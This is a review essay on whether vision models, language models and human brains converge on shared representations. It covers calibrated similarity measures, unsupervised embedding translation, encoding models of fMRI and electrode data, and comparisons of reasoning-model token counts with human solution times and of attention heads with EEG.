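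Much of the agreement came from a few broad patterns. When the team kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, the correlation was 0.75. Adding all the weaker directions reduced it to 0.55, although these carried consistent information within each model. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently.

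Their figures are less clear-cut than this conclusion suggests. When they ranked pairs within each class separately, agreement between a vision model and a language model was 77 to 85 per cent of that between two vision models. For the average positions of whole classes, the figure was about 84 per cent. With rich captions, the models therefore also share much of the order within a class. The evidence is strong that the models' fine structure differs, but weaker that they share hardly any of it.

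### Correcting for size and search

Even the broad agreement could partly reflect how researchers measure it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two ways larger models can appear more alike without being so. Some measures give higher scores when hidden states contain more numbers, even if those numbers are random. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match will be higher by chance.

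Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After 200 shuffles, they took a threshold, τ, that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. If the real score is 0.30 and τ is 0.20, for example, the calibrated score is 0.125.

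The team applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and the original 1,024 Wikipedia items. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. The correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed at about 0.85, but the distances to those neighbours did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the whole arrangement.

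A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. The calibration mainly concerns whether agreement rises with ability, and two models can agree well above chance even if it doesn't. Koepke and colleagues also dispute the word "local", because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test. In their view, the agreement that remained after calibration and the agreement that faded both reflect the same broad overlap.

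### Near whom, or how far?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes a different objection. Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them, so the difference in results could come from the use of distances rather than from the local or global scale of the measures.

To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the items. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and more capable models generally shared more. The tree score also correlated at 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour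 score.

The team then gave each shared neighbour or link less credit the more its length differed between the models. On the most tolerant setting, where a 1 per cent difference in length removes about 1 per cent of the credit, the two scores fell to 86 and 83 per cent of their original values. On a much stricter setting, where the same difference removes 63 per cent of the credit, they fell to 5.8 and 5.5 per cent. A test this strict would probably lower the score of any two models, so the trend is more informative. As the test became stricter, more capable models lost most of their advantage at both scales. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

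However, a spanning tree may be less global than it appears. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. About 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind, so the tree score mostly repeats the score for one neighbour. The remaining shared links exceeded chance but were not shown to increase with model size. Under some settings, a calibrated global measure still rose with the size of the language model, so global convergence remains an open question.

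All three groups of critics accept that vision and language models agree more than chance on which items belong together, and none finds that the models share the same full set of distances between items. They disagree about how much the nearest-neighbour result means. Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues treat it as real convergence of a limited kind. But both used the original 1,024 items and older language models, so neither group addresses Koepke and colleagues' finding that the agreement weakens when the alternatives are closer. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, also find a large gap between modalities. Separately trained vision and language models could agree more than models trained to match pictures with text, but still far less than two models of the same modality.

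### Translating without a dictionary

The most impressive evidence for a common structure comes from text models alone. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, its embedding. Different models give the same text completely different lists. A program can learn to translate between two models' embeddings from enough examples of the same text in both, but it then relies heavily on those examples. Jha and colleagues instead gave their program embeddings of a million texts from one model and embeddings of a million other texts from a second model, with no information about which texts were similar.

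The program, vec2vec, converts lists from both models into a common format and then into the format of either. Its training combines four requirements:

- A second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
- Converting an embedding into the common format and back should restore it.
- Translating it into the other model's format and back should also restore it.
- Texts should keep their similarities to one another after translation.

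This is like matching two unlabelled maps of a country by the pattern of its towns, which can work only if the patterns are similar and distinctive enough.

Jha and colleagues tested the program by translating an embedding and searching for the closest of 8,192 real ones. For models built on different base networks, the closest embedding was the correct one 82 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with almost never without translation. The average cosine similarity between a translation and the correct embedding was 0.74 to 0.87 for these models, and up to 0.92 for more closely related ones. The matches are better evidence than the similarities, because a simpler method sometimes reached similar cosine values while almost never finding the right text.

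This is hard to explain unless the models have much more in common than a few broad categories, but it doesn't contradict Koepke and colleagues, who also found close agreement among language models. Jha and colleagues limit their version of the hypothesis to models with the same modality and training goal, so their main result provides little evidence about whether images and text lead to the same representation.

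The method is also unreliable. With unrelated models, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80 per cent accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for related ones. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, accuracy for unrelated models was between 1 and 60 per cent. It ranged from 0 to 72 per cent when one of the models was CLIP, which was trained on captioned images.

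In one small experiment with pictures, Jha and colleagues translated a text-only model's representations of captions into CLIP's format and used them to search 5,000 images. The right image was in the top sixteen results for 23 per cent of captions, compared with 75 per cent using CLIP's own representations and 0.3 per cent by chance. But CLIP's training had already connected pictures with words, so the translation only had to connect one representation of text with another.

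*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) makes the stronger claim that vision models' representations of pictures and language models' representations of text approximately match after a rotation. If they matched exactly, every cosine similarity would be the same in both models and the nearest-neighbour score would be 1. The scores in large galleries are low, so any such match is either quite approximate or holds in a different space from the hidden states that Koepke and colleagues compared.

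### Does a shared world explain the agreement?

Huh and colleagues extend their argument to brains, which also have to extract structure from sights, sounds and words. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as another projection of the same reality, alongside images and text. If that is right, models should resemble brains more as they get larger, learn more tasks and take in more kinds of data. Researchers can test this prediction with brain recordings.

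Coarse agreement between vision and language models gives the idea some support. Dogs and telephones differ in so many ways that almost any system that handles both will do better if it separates them. But people also took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided which things deserve a name. Both kinds of data may therefore reflect human categories, and the models could agree because they learned from the same culture. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) favours this kind of explanation. It finds that representations in 58 models covering three modalities converge towards language, and it attributes this to the structure that language imposes on experience. It offers this as an interpretation, without a formal proof, and does not test sound or touch.

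Agreement among models can also come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models scored 0.864 on CKA before any training and only 0.612 after it. The untrained models had learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must have another source, such as their common architecture. This would not explain similarity between models and brains, since brains are not transformers. But it does mean that similarity between models is not always evidence that they have learned about the same world.

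Systems that learn about the same world may match only in their broad categories. A brain and a model could both group dogs with wolves but differ on which two dogs are most alike, because that depends more on the senses, the body and what the system uses the information for. Comparing how they represent dogs and telephones would not reveal this difference. Researchers would have to test them on many similar things within one category, where vision and language models also begin to differ from each other.

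## How well do language models predict human brain activity, and what does that show?

If brains and models both recover the structure of the same world, as the Platonic hypothesis suggests, a model's hidden states for a story should help predict the brain activity of someone listening to it. They do, and how well they predict it is one measure of brain alignment. Researchers disagree about how much of this success is due to language and what it shows about the brain.

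### From hidden states to a score

Most studies measure brain alignment with an encoding model, a small statistical model that predicts brain activity from a language model's hidden states. Of the 25 fMRI studies that *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviews, 22 used one. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) divides an encoding model into two parts. The first, here the language model, turns text into a list of numbers, and the second, a linear readout, predicts brain activity from those numbers.

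To build one, researchers record a person's brain while they listen to a story, and give the transcript to the language model. They take the hidden state h for each word at one layer and look for a list of weights w, so that

predicted activity = h · w

comes as close as possible to the activity recorded at one place in the brain. A hidden state may have thousands of numbers, while the experiment may have only a few hundred sentences. Many sets of weights would then fit the recordings perfectly, noise included, and fail on anything new. Ridge regression, the usual remedy, penalises large weights. It chooses the w that minimises

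Σ (yᵢ − hᵢ · w)² + λ|w|²

where yᵢ is the recorded activity for word i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With fMRI, researchers also have to allow for the slow response of blood flow, often by including delays of 2 to 8 seconds.

The researchers then use the fitted weights to predict brain activity for a part of the story they left out of the fitting, and correlate the prediction with the recording. This correlation is the brain score. Fitting the weights to the brain recordings doesn't change the language model. The fit can use whatever information in a hidden state helps predict brain activity and ignore the rest.

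Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, from how consistently a person's brain responds when the same sentence is repeated, or from how well other people's responses predict that person's. They often correct a model's brain score by dividing it by this ceiling. A model that scores 0.30 against a ceiling of 0.32 has a corrected score of 0.94, even though it accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in the recording (0.30 squared). Any error in the ceiling carries over into the corrected score. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) is about how far such estimates can be trusted.

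### Layers and milliseconds

A model processes a word layer by layer, while the brain processes it over several hundred milliseconds. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, tested whether the order of the layers corresponds to the timing of brain activity. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. Seven had electrodes in the four language areas the team studied. The team gave the transcript to GPT2-XL, a model with 48 layers.

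For each electrode, the team fitted a separate encoding model for each of the 48 layers at each of 161 moments, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. In Broca's area, a frontal-lobe region important for language, early layers predicted activity best near the start of the word, and later layers did so somewhat afterwards. The correlation between a layer's number and the time of its best prediction was 0.85. The main analysis used the 1,709 words that GPT2-XL had predicted correctly, but the same order appeared for words it had predicted incorrectly, and with Llama-2.

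The order was even clearer in the temporal pole (0.93), where the best moment moved from about 100 milliseconds before the word began to about 400 after. The order did not appear in an area near the primary auditory cortex. Tiesinga and colleagues' recordings also point to the temporal pole as the site of the semantic hub. But Goldstein and colleagues had only six electrodes there, and their patients only listened, so their result can't show whether the region combines information from different senses.

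The team tested whether the relationship could arise simply because early layers represent the previous word, late layers the current one, and the layers between them a mixture. They made 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in different proportions, and the real layers showed a significantly stronger relationship. The figure of 0.85 is still weaker evidence than it looks, because each layer only adds to the one before, so the 48 points on the graph are far from independent. It is more reassuring that a separate analysis, which allowed for differences between electrodes and patients, also found the effect.

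Goldstein and colleagues also fitted encoding models to descriptions from traditional linguistics, which covered each word's sounds, meaningful parts, grammar and meaning. These models predicted brain activity less accurately, and the four levels did not follow one another in time. This counts against one way of turning linguistic theory into numbers, and the team acknowledges that another might do better.

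Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, found a similar order with 17 models and brain recordings of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. This order is better evidence about processing than a single score, because several stages have to match. But any system that starts from a word's form and works towards its meaning in context might show it, whatever it does at each stage. Goldstein and colleagues also point out that the transformer goes through its sequence in separate layers, while the brain seems to go through it over time within a single region, which is more like a recurrent network.

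### Across languages

An encoding model can also test whether different languages produce similar brain activity. De Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain*, studied 21 languages and found that encoding models could predict brain activity for languages they had not been fitted on. For this to work, the language model has to produce similar hidden states for similar content in different languages, as Wu and colleagues found it does. The brains of people who speak those languages also have to respond similarly to similar content.

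The study's title identifies the common component as meaning. That is plausible, but languages also share other features, such as the beginnings and ends of sentences and changes in speaking rate. Transfer between languages is evidence of shared meaning only to the extent that it exceeds what such features can predict. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), as its title says, supports the transfer more than the usual explanations of it.

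Some types of training data may matter more than others. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) attributes the brain-like arrangement of hidden states to training on natural language, not to abstractions learned from code.

### Pictures predicted from captions

Language models can help predict brain activity even when people aren't hearing or reading words. In 2025, Adrien Doerig and colleagues reported that a language model's representation of a picture's caption matches brain activity in people looking at the picture. They also trained vision networks to produce the caption's representation directly from the picture.

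In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) asked whether people's own judgements show the same overlap. In one session, 63 participants arranged 100 photographs of everyday scenes on a screen, placing similar ones close together. In another, they did the same with captions, each hidden behind an asterisk until they pointed at it. Each session gave a distance for each of the 4,950 pairs. Averaged over participants, the distances for pictures and captions correlated at 0.78.

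The team then used these distances to predict how similar the brain responses to the pictures were in eight other people. Predictions from the picture judgements reached a correlation of 0.36, and those from the caption judgements reached 0.35, in much the same visual areas. Caption judgements also predicted the similarity of brain responses when they came only from people who had not yet seen the pictures.

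A further comparison used two vision networks with the same design and the same training pictures. One had learned to name the categories of things in a picture, and the other to produce a language model's representation of the picture's caption. The second matched people's judgements better, for pictures as well as captions. The networks differed only in what they had learned to produce, so the likely cause is that a caption's representation holds more information than a list of category labels. For example, it reflects that a dog on a beach is a little like a horse in a field, whereas the labels treat all categories as equally different.

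The agreement may be coarser than the figure of 0.78 suggests. The average correlation between one person's picture judgements and another's caption judgements was only 0.16, so much of the agreement appears only when individual differences cancel out. The 100 scenes were also chosen to cover as wide a range of caption meanings as possible. Broad differences, such as those between people, animals, rooms and landscapes, could therefore account for most of the agreement, as they did when Koepke and colleagues compared vision models with language models. Choosing the scenes by their captions may also have favoured the network trained on captions.

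These results don't point to a semantic hub either. Simkova and colleagues note that the match was in the visual system, rather than in a region not tied to any one sense. This fits with the work on decoders, which found information common to pictures and sentences across much of the cortex. The participants may also have pictured the scenes as they read, although a text-only language model matched their judgements too.

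*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) examined which layers produce such predictions. In two models, predictions were most accurate just after the layers whose hidden states varied along the most independent directions. This roughly fits the claim in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) that alignment comes from how models build abstractions from their input.

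### Word rate, position and neighbouring sentences

Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences in a passage tend to produce similar recordings whatever they are about. In a careless test, this similarity can produce a high brain score. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found this problem in the field's most cited study, by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021). Schrimpf's team compared 43 models and reported that GPT2-XL accounted for all of the explainable variation in one dataset. But they had shuffled the data before dividing it into fitting and test sets, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the fitting set.

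Hadidi and colleagues built a model that represented only which sentences came from the same passage and how close together they were, with no information about the words. With shuffled data, it did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets in the 2021 study. When the team kept whole passages, sentences or stories out of the fitting, this model's score fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed well above zero.

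The team then tried to explain what was left with features that need no language model. These included the position of a word or sentence in the text and word rate, the number of words in a given stretch of time. For the dataset of short passages, they added GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. The table shows how much of GPT2-XL's success the simple models could account for.

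| Dataset | Explained by closeness in time (shuffled data) | Explained by simple features (longer stretches kept out) | Where GPT2-XL added something significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages, fMRI, 10 people | over 80% | over 85% | about 3.4% of small brain volumes (voxels) |
| Single sentences, electrodes, 5 people | over 50% | over 80% | about 4.7% of electrodes |
| Stories, fMRI, 5 people | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | no brain region |

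These figures do not show that all brain alignment is an error. GloVe captures word meanings, and predicting brain activity from them is a real result, though it doesn't require a large language model. Position may also correlate with meaning. In the dataset of single sentences, activity at many electrodes grows as a sentence goes on and its meaning builds up, and Hadidi and colleagues leave open whether the brain is responding to the position or the meaning.

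An untrained transformer, whose internal numbers are random, predicts brain activity surprisingly well. This had led some researchers to suggest that the architecture is brain-like even before it learns anything. However, position and word rate accounted for more than 98 per cent of what an untrained GPT2-XL could predict in these datasets. That makes sense because a transformer receives each token's position as part of its input, and adding up hidden states over a longer sentence gives a different total even if the numbers are random.

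The 2021 study also found that models that were better at predicting the next word were better at predicting brain activity, and took this as evidence that the brain predicts words too. With the better test, this relationship disappeared among models that use context. Studies with longer stories and more data often find the relationship, and Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the three datasets. They checked 28 studies that used other data and found that only one had shuffled its data.

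### Are larger models more like the brain?

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that larger language models should align better with the brain. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* supports this with brain recordings from epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute story. Some of the models it compared were trained on the same text, so differences in training data can't explain why the larger ones predicted brain activity better.

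Larger models, however, usually have longer hidden states, so the regression has more features to fit with. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) finds that size does not reliably predict alignment once the number of features is the same. One study in the review of 25 compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same shape, and the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, still found the correlations after reducing the number of dimensions, so length alone does not explain why models match the brain. But the evidence that making models larger makes them more brain-like is weak so far.

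Even in a large model, the prediction seems to depend on very little of each hidden state. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) looked for the directions, or weighted mixtures of all the numbers in a hidden state, that are most useful for predicting brain activity. They used recordings from the same podcast, a film and spoken stories, with six kinds of language model, including an untrained GPT-2. The full prediction needed only 1 to 3 per cent as many directions as there are numbers in a hidden state, with an average of 20 directions for the podcast.

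These directions differed from the ones along which the hidden states vary most, and the team needed hundreds of those to do as well. Directions chosen without a participant's data also worked for that participant, so they were not specific to one brain. They transferred only partly from one dataset to another.

Paris and Finn offer two explanations for the small number of directions. The recordings may be so coarse that twenty directions capture everything in them, or the models may lack much of what the brain represents. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show that the other 97 per cent of a hidden state is unlike the brain.

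Compared with the main directions of variation, the useful directions made it easier to recover a word's position in its sentence and how uncertain the next word was. In some cases they also made it easier to recover how loud the speaker was, although the model had seen only a transcript. Something in the words must correlate with loudness, perhaps because people stress certain words, and the regression uses that correlation to predict the brain's response to sound the model never received.

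It is also unclear whether alignment extends to the structure of a sentence, such as who bit whom in "the dog bit the man". When Hadidi and colleagues isolated the grammatical part of a model's representations, position and word rate accounted for over 80 per cent of what it could predict in the short passages, so they concluded that this dataset is unsuitable for the question. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with each other, giving one a sentence and another a version with the roles changed. The two remained almost as well aligned as before, although changes to negation reduced alignment from 0.43 to 0.18. If two models can match this well when their sentences differ in who did what, a match between a model and a brain might also come mostly from the words.

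### From prediction to shared principles

In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) think brains and language models have arrived at similar solutions. On their account, both represent sounds, grammar and meaning together, as patterns of activity over many units, which neuroscientists call a population code. Both also learn from the patterns of language in use, without explicit rules. For example, English speakers say that something drives a person crazy or bananas, but not that it drives them sad. A linguist might look for a rule behind this, but a language model just learns which adjectives tend to follow, and Nastase and colleagues suspect that people do much the same. They conclude that refining theories based on rules and symbols will not explain how the brain produces language.

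Murphy objected in September 2026 that alignment does not identify a mechanism. Nastase and colleagues largely accept this. They write that a successful encoding model does not by itself show that the brain has a similar architecture or algorithm, and they list differences in circuits, learning rule, goal and training material. They say they defend a narrower claim, that brains and models share a representational format, the high-dimensional population code. The dispute is therefore about how strongly alignment supports that claim, and whether the claim supports their larger conclusions about language.

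Prediction on new material shows that hidden states and brain activity share some information. This conclusion still holds after the corrections by Hadidi and colleagues, although little of the shared information in those three datasets is specific to large language models. Prediction alone does not show which information is shared, as the loudness example illustrates.

Language models and the brain could represent the same information in different formats. A regression can predict brain activity using a weighted sum of the numbers in many kinds of list, including the hand-made linguistic descriptions that Goldstein and colleagues tried, which predicted it to some extent. The evidence for population codes in the brain comes mainly from decades of other neuroscience, and encoding models add only a little. They also don't confirm that the shared code is high-dimensional, since twenty directions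 were enough for the podcast. There may be further similarities that the recordings are too coarse to show, but encoding models don't yet provide evidence of them.

The evidence that models and brains share principles of learning is weaker still. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* calls it a fallacy to infer that the brain predicts words because a model trained to predict words matches its activity. It is safer to infer a difference from a failure to match. A model that works as the brain does should predict brain activity, so a model that fails to do so probably works differently. The link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity might have strengthened the case for shared principles, but it depends on the dataset.

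Vision researchers could check whether a network's layers matched the brain's stages of visual processing in the right order, because neuroscientists already knew the main stages. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that nobody knows the stages of language processing well enough to do the same, and that no criterion yet separates a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation. The order in time that Goldstein and colleagues found comes closest to such a criterion, but they had to use the model's own layers to define the stages. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares attention heads with EEG and concludes that the most brain-like heads are not the ones that compute.

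Murphy's objection therefore holds against the strong reading of alignment, but it does not show that the mechanisms differ. Finding out whether they do requires experiments that alter the system being studied. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) recommends treating alignment as the start of a search for mechanisms, and comparing altered versions of the same model to see which parts of the model its match with brain activity depends on.

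*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) compared models deliberately made poor at predicting brain activity with well-matched models that had kept this ability. The poor predictors did substantially worse on language tasks, so whatever allows hidden states to predict brain activity also seems to be useful for language. But the experiment changed only the models. To show that the brain uses the same information in the same way, researchers would also have to disturb the brain, for example with magnetic stimulation, and check whether people then make the same mistakes as a correspondingly damaged model.

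## Do language models reason by the same steps as people?

Many chatbots can now work through a hard problem in writing before they answer. Developers train these reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without prescribing the steps. Researchers can compare the written working, or chain of thought, with human thinking, for example by checking whether a model writes more on the problems that take people longer. They can also look inside the model for the parts that produce the answer.

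### Solution times and tokens

In November 2025, a team led by Evelina Fedorenko reported that reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes how Andrea de Varda gave people and models the same seven kinds of problem. He timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' reasoning, because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on the problem. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and the ARC challenge took the most. In ARC problems, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

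*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the average correlation between the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 generated and the time people took was 0.57 among problems of the same kind and 0.97 between kinds. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89 within single kinds. An earlier version of the study, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found both results with four kinds of problem.

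The larger correlation is less informative because it rests on seven averages, and almost any solver would find a grid puzzle more work than a short sum. The correlation of 0.57 comes from many separate problems, but it means token counts account for only about a third of the variation in how long people took (0.57² = 0.32).

Similar effort also didn't lead to similar accuracy. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with that of the human participants on every kind of task except the grids.

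| Kind of problem | Problems | People | Human accuracy (%) | DeepSeek-R1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | 60 | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 | 84.6 | 100.0 |
| Checking statements for consistency | 20 | 84 | 83.9 | 100.0 |
| Relations, such as who is taller than whom | 84 | 310 | 72.1 | 94.2 |
| Everyday judgements of cause | 144 | 58 | 81.6 | 88.9 |

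On the problems about relations, people were wrong more than 25% of the time and the model about 6% of the time. If both followed the same steps, the model was far less likely to make a mistake in carrying them out.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, relies on writing more to solve harder problems. They varied the length of its working, and in one condition removed the working entirely, but accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. On a dozen additions, the model also wrote about as much for one-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers, although people took longer to add two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models learned in training to give longer answers to problems that look hard, whether or not they need the extra length.

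This is a fair test, but the problems may have been too easy. A strong model might solve them without writing out any steps, much as an adult can add 5 and 3 without counting. The test would be more decisive on problems that the model can solve only by writing out its steps.

Hu and Wang ran two sizes of the same OpenAI model at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The correlation with human times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 across models and tasks, but it barely changed with the effort setting. They interpret this as a sign that the likeness is a stable result of training. However, at least in arithmetic, the setting also barely changed how much the models wrote, and Hu and Wang say that an unchanged correlation is uninformative in that case.

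Within arithmetic, they also compared easier sums with harder ones in four ways, including two numbers against three and sums with and without carrying. The models wrote more tokens for the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons, though these were 16 comparisons repeated at three nearly identical settings. Carrying clearly slowed people down when the sums were in digits, but not reliably when they were in words. Similarly, the larger model wrote reliably more when sums in digits required carrying, but not when the sums were in words. A model that wrote a standard amount for each kind of problem wouldn't show these differences.

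How a model learns to write its working also matters. Developers often make a small reasoning model by distillation, training it to copy a larger model's working. Hu and colleagues tested six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models' average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. The distilled models wrote at length, but their working was mostly what they would have written without distillation, stretched to about 2.4 times the length.

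Hu and colleagues conclude that human-like effort emerges from reinforcement learning, but their own figures make this doubtful. Before distillation, the six small models already had an average correlation of 0.53 when simply told to think step by step. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.56. Reinforcement learning may have added a little, but most of the similarity was there without it. Some of the similarity doesn't even require written reasoning. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that where people answered more slowly, models gave the possible answers more similar probabilities.

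The same problems seem to be hard for all these systems, but that could be a fact about the problems. Adding a third number to a sum is more work for a person, a model or a pocket calculator. In a letter summarised by Hu and Wang, Dujmović makes a similar objection, comparing a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike and have different mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a likeness at the rational level, not the level of the algorithm. The rational level concerns what a problem demands of a sensible solver. This claim is reasonable, but it means giving up the idea that solution times reveal common steps.

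Total effort also doesn't show how a solver spends it. Two solvers could be slowest on the same problems even if one makes steady progress and the other keeps repeating the same steps. Reading a model's chain of thought doesn't settle this, because it can contain errors and nonsense even when the answer is right. De Varda takes that as a sign that the real computation happens inside the model in some non-linguistic form.

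### Heads that cause an answer and heads that represent a relation

Suppose a language model is given the examples hot → cold and big → small, then has to complete "clean → ?". To answer "dirty", it has to recognise that the paired words are opposites and apply that relation to "clean". In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) asked whether the attention heads that cause the model to answer "dirty" are the same ones that represent opposition in general.

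To find the heads that cause the answer, they scrambled the examples (house → cold, eagle → small) so that the model could no longer infer the relation. They then replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts and measured how far this restored the right answer:

effect of a head = P("dirty" | scrambled prompt, head replaced) − P("dirty" | scrambled prompt)

The outputs of the heads with the largest average effects, added together, form a function vector.

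To find the heads that represent the relation, the team calculated the cosine similarity between each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. It then correlated these similarities with a table containing 1 for each pair of prompts about the same relation and 0 for every other pair. A head has a high correlation if its output for hot → cold resembles its outputs for the French *grand* → *petit* and for a multiple-choice question about opposites, but differs from its output for cat → cats. The outputs of the heads with the highest correlations form a concept vector.

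The experiment's 1,050 prompts covered seven relations, including opposites, plurals and cause and effect, each presented in English, in French or Spanish, and as multiple-choice questions. In four Llama and Qwen models, the two methods picked out almost entirely different heads. Their top-ten lists shared no heads in three of the models and one head in the fourth. The two kinds of head were in similar layers, so the models don't simply represent the relation at one depth and use it at another.

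Function vectors depended heavily on the format of the prompt. In the larger Llama model, vectors from prompts in the same format had an average similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered all seven relations. Vectors for the same relation had almost no similarity when one came from an open question and the other from a multiple-choice question. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though the format still had a slight effect on them.

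The difference is easiest to see when researchers add the vectors to a running model. One prompt gave three pairs of opposites, then two English words with their French translations, and then the word "salty". Without an added vector, the larger Llama model favoured the French translation, *salé*, and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2 per cent. The table shows which token's probability rose most when the researchers added a vector for opposites, and by how many percentage points.

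| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", 56 | "sweet", 49 |
| Open questions in French | the start of a French word, "su", 31 | "sweet", 54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, 53 | "sweet", 35 |

A function vector taken from multiple-choice questions made the model start an answer option instead of giving the opposite of "salty". This suggests why the two kinds of vector differ. To answer correctly, a model needs the relation, but it also has to produce a French word or a lettered option at the right moment. The heads with the most influence on the answer seem to carry that information along with the relation.

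The example makes concept vectors look somewhat better than they did overall. Across all the tests, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors were mainly more consistent. But concept vectors did change the model's answers, so the heads behind them have some effect. Replacing one head at a time can also miss heads that matter, because others may carry the same information. The experiment therefore shows that the parts with the most influence on an answer differ from the parts with the most general representation, but not that a model ignores the general representation when it reasons.

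### Brain-like heads and the AAABAAA task

Brain activity might resemble the activity of an attention head that represents the pattern, one that produces the answer, or neither. Pinier and colleagues laid the groundwork for testing this in *Large language models show signs of alignment with human neurocognition during abstract reasoning* (2025). They showed 25 adults seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and asked them to choose the eighth, here B, from four options. There were eight patterns and 400 trials, spread over five sessions. The team tracked eye movements and used EEG to record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Frontal activity resembled the hidden states in the language model layers that best encoded the patterns.

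*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* compares individual attention heads with human brain activity. For each pattern, the researchers averaged the EEG signal from 17 frontal electrodes over the 600 milliseconds after a participant's eyes settled on an icon. They then measured how much the signals differed between each pair of the eight patterns, which gave 28 numbers. A head's brain score is the correlation between these numbers and the corresponding differences in the head's output. The researchers also gave every head a causal score and a concept score, much as Opiełka and colleagues had done.

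The models saw words in place of icons, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", after three solved examples. The 17 models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and were mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. Llama-3.1-70B got 70.5 per cent right, and Phi-4, a much smaller model, got 82 per cent.

A head's brain score was almost uncorrelated with its causal score. The average correlation was 0.017, and it was below 0.08 in every model. The brain score correlated slightly more with the concept score, at 0.10 on average, but this ranged from −0.20 to 0.33 across models. The correlation was positive in all the Llama models and negative in the Qwen models that had undergone instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

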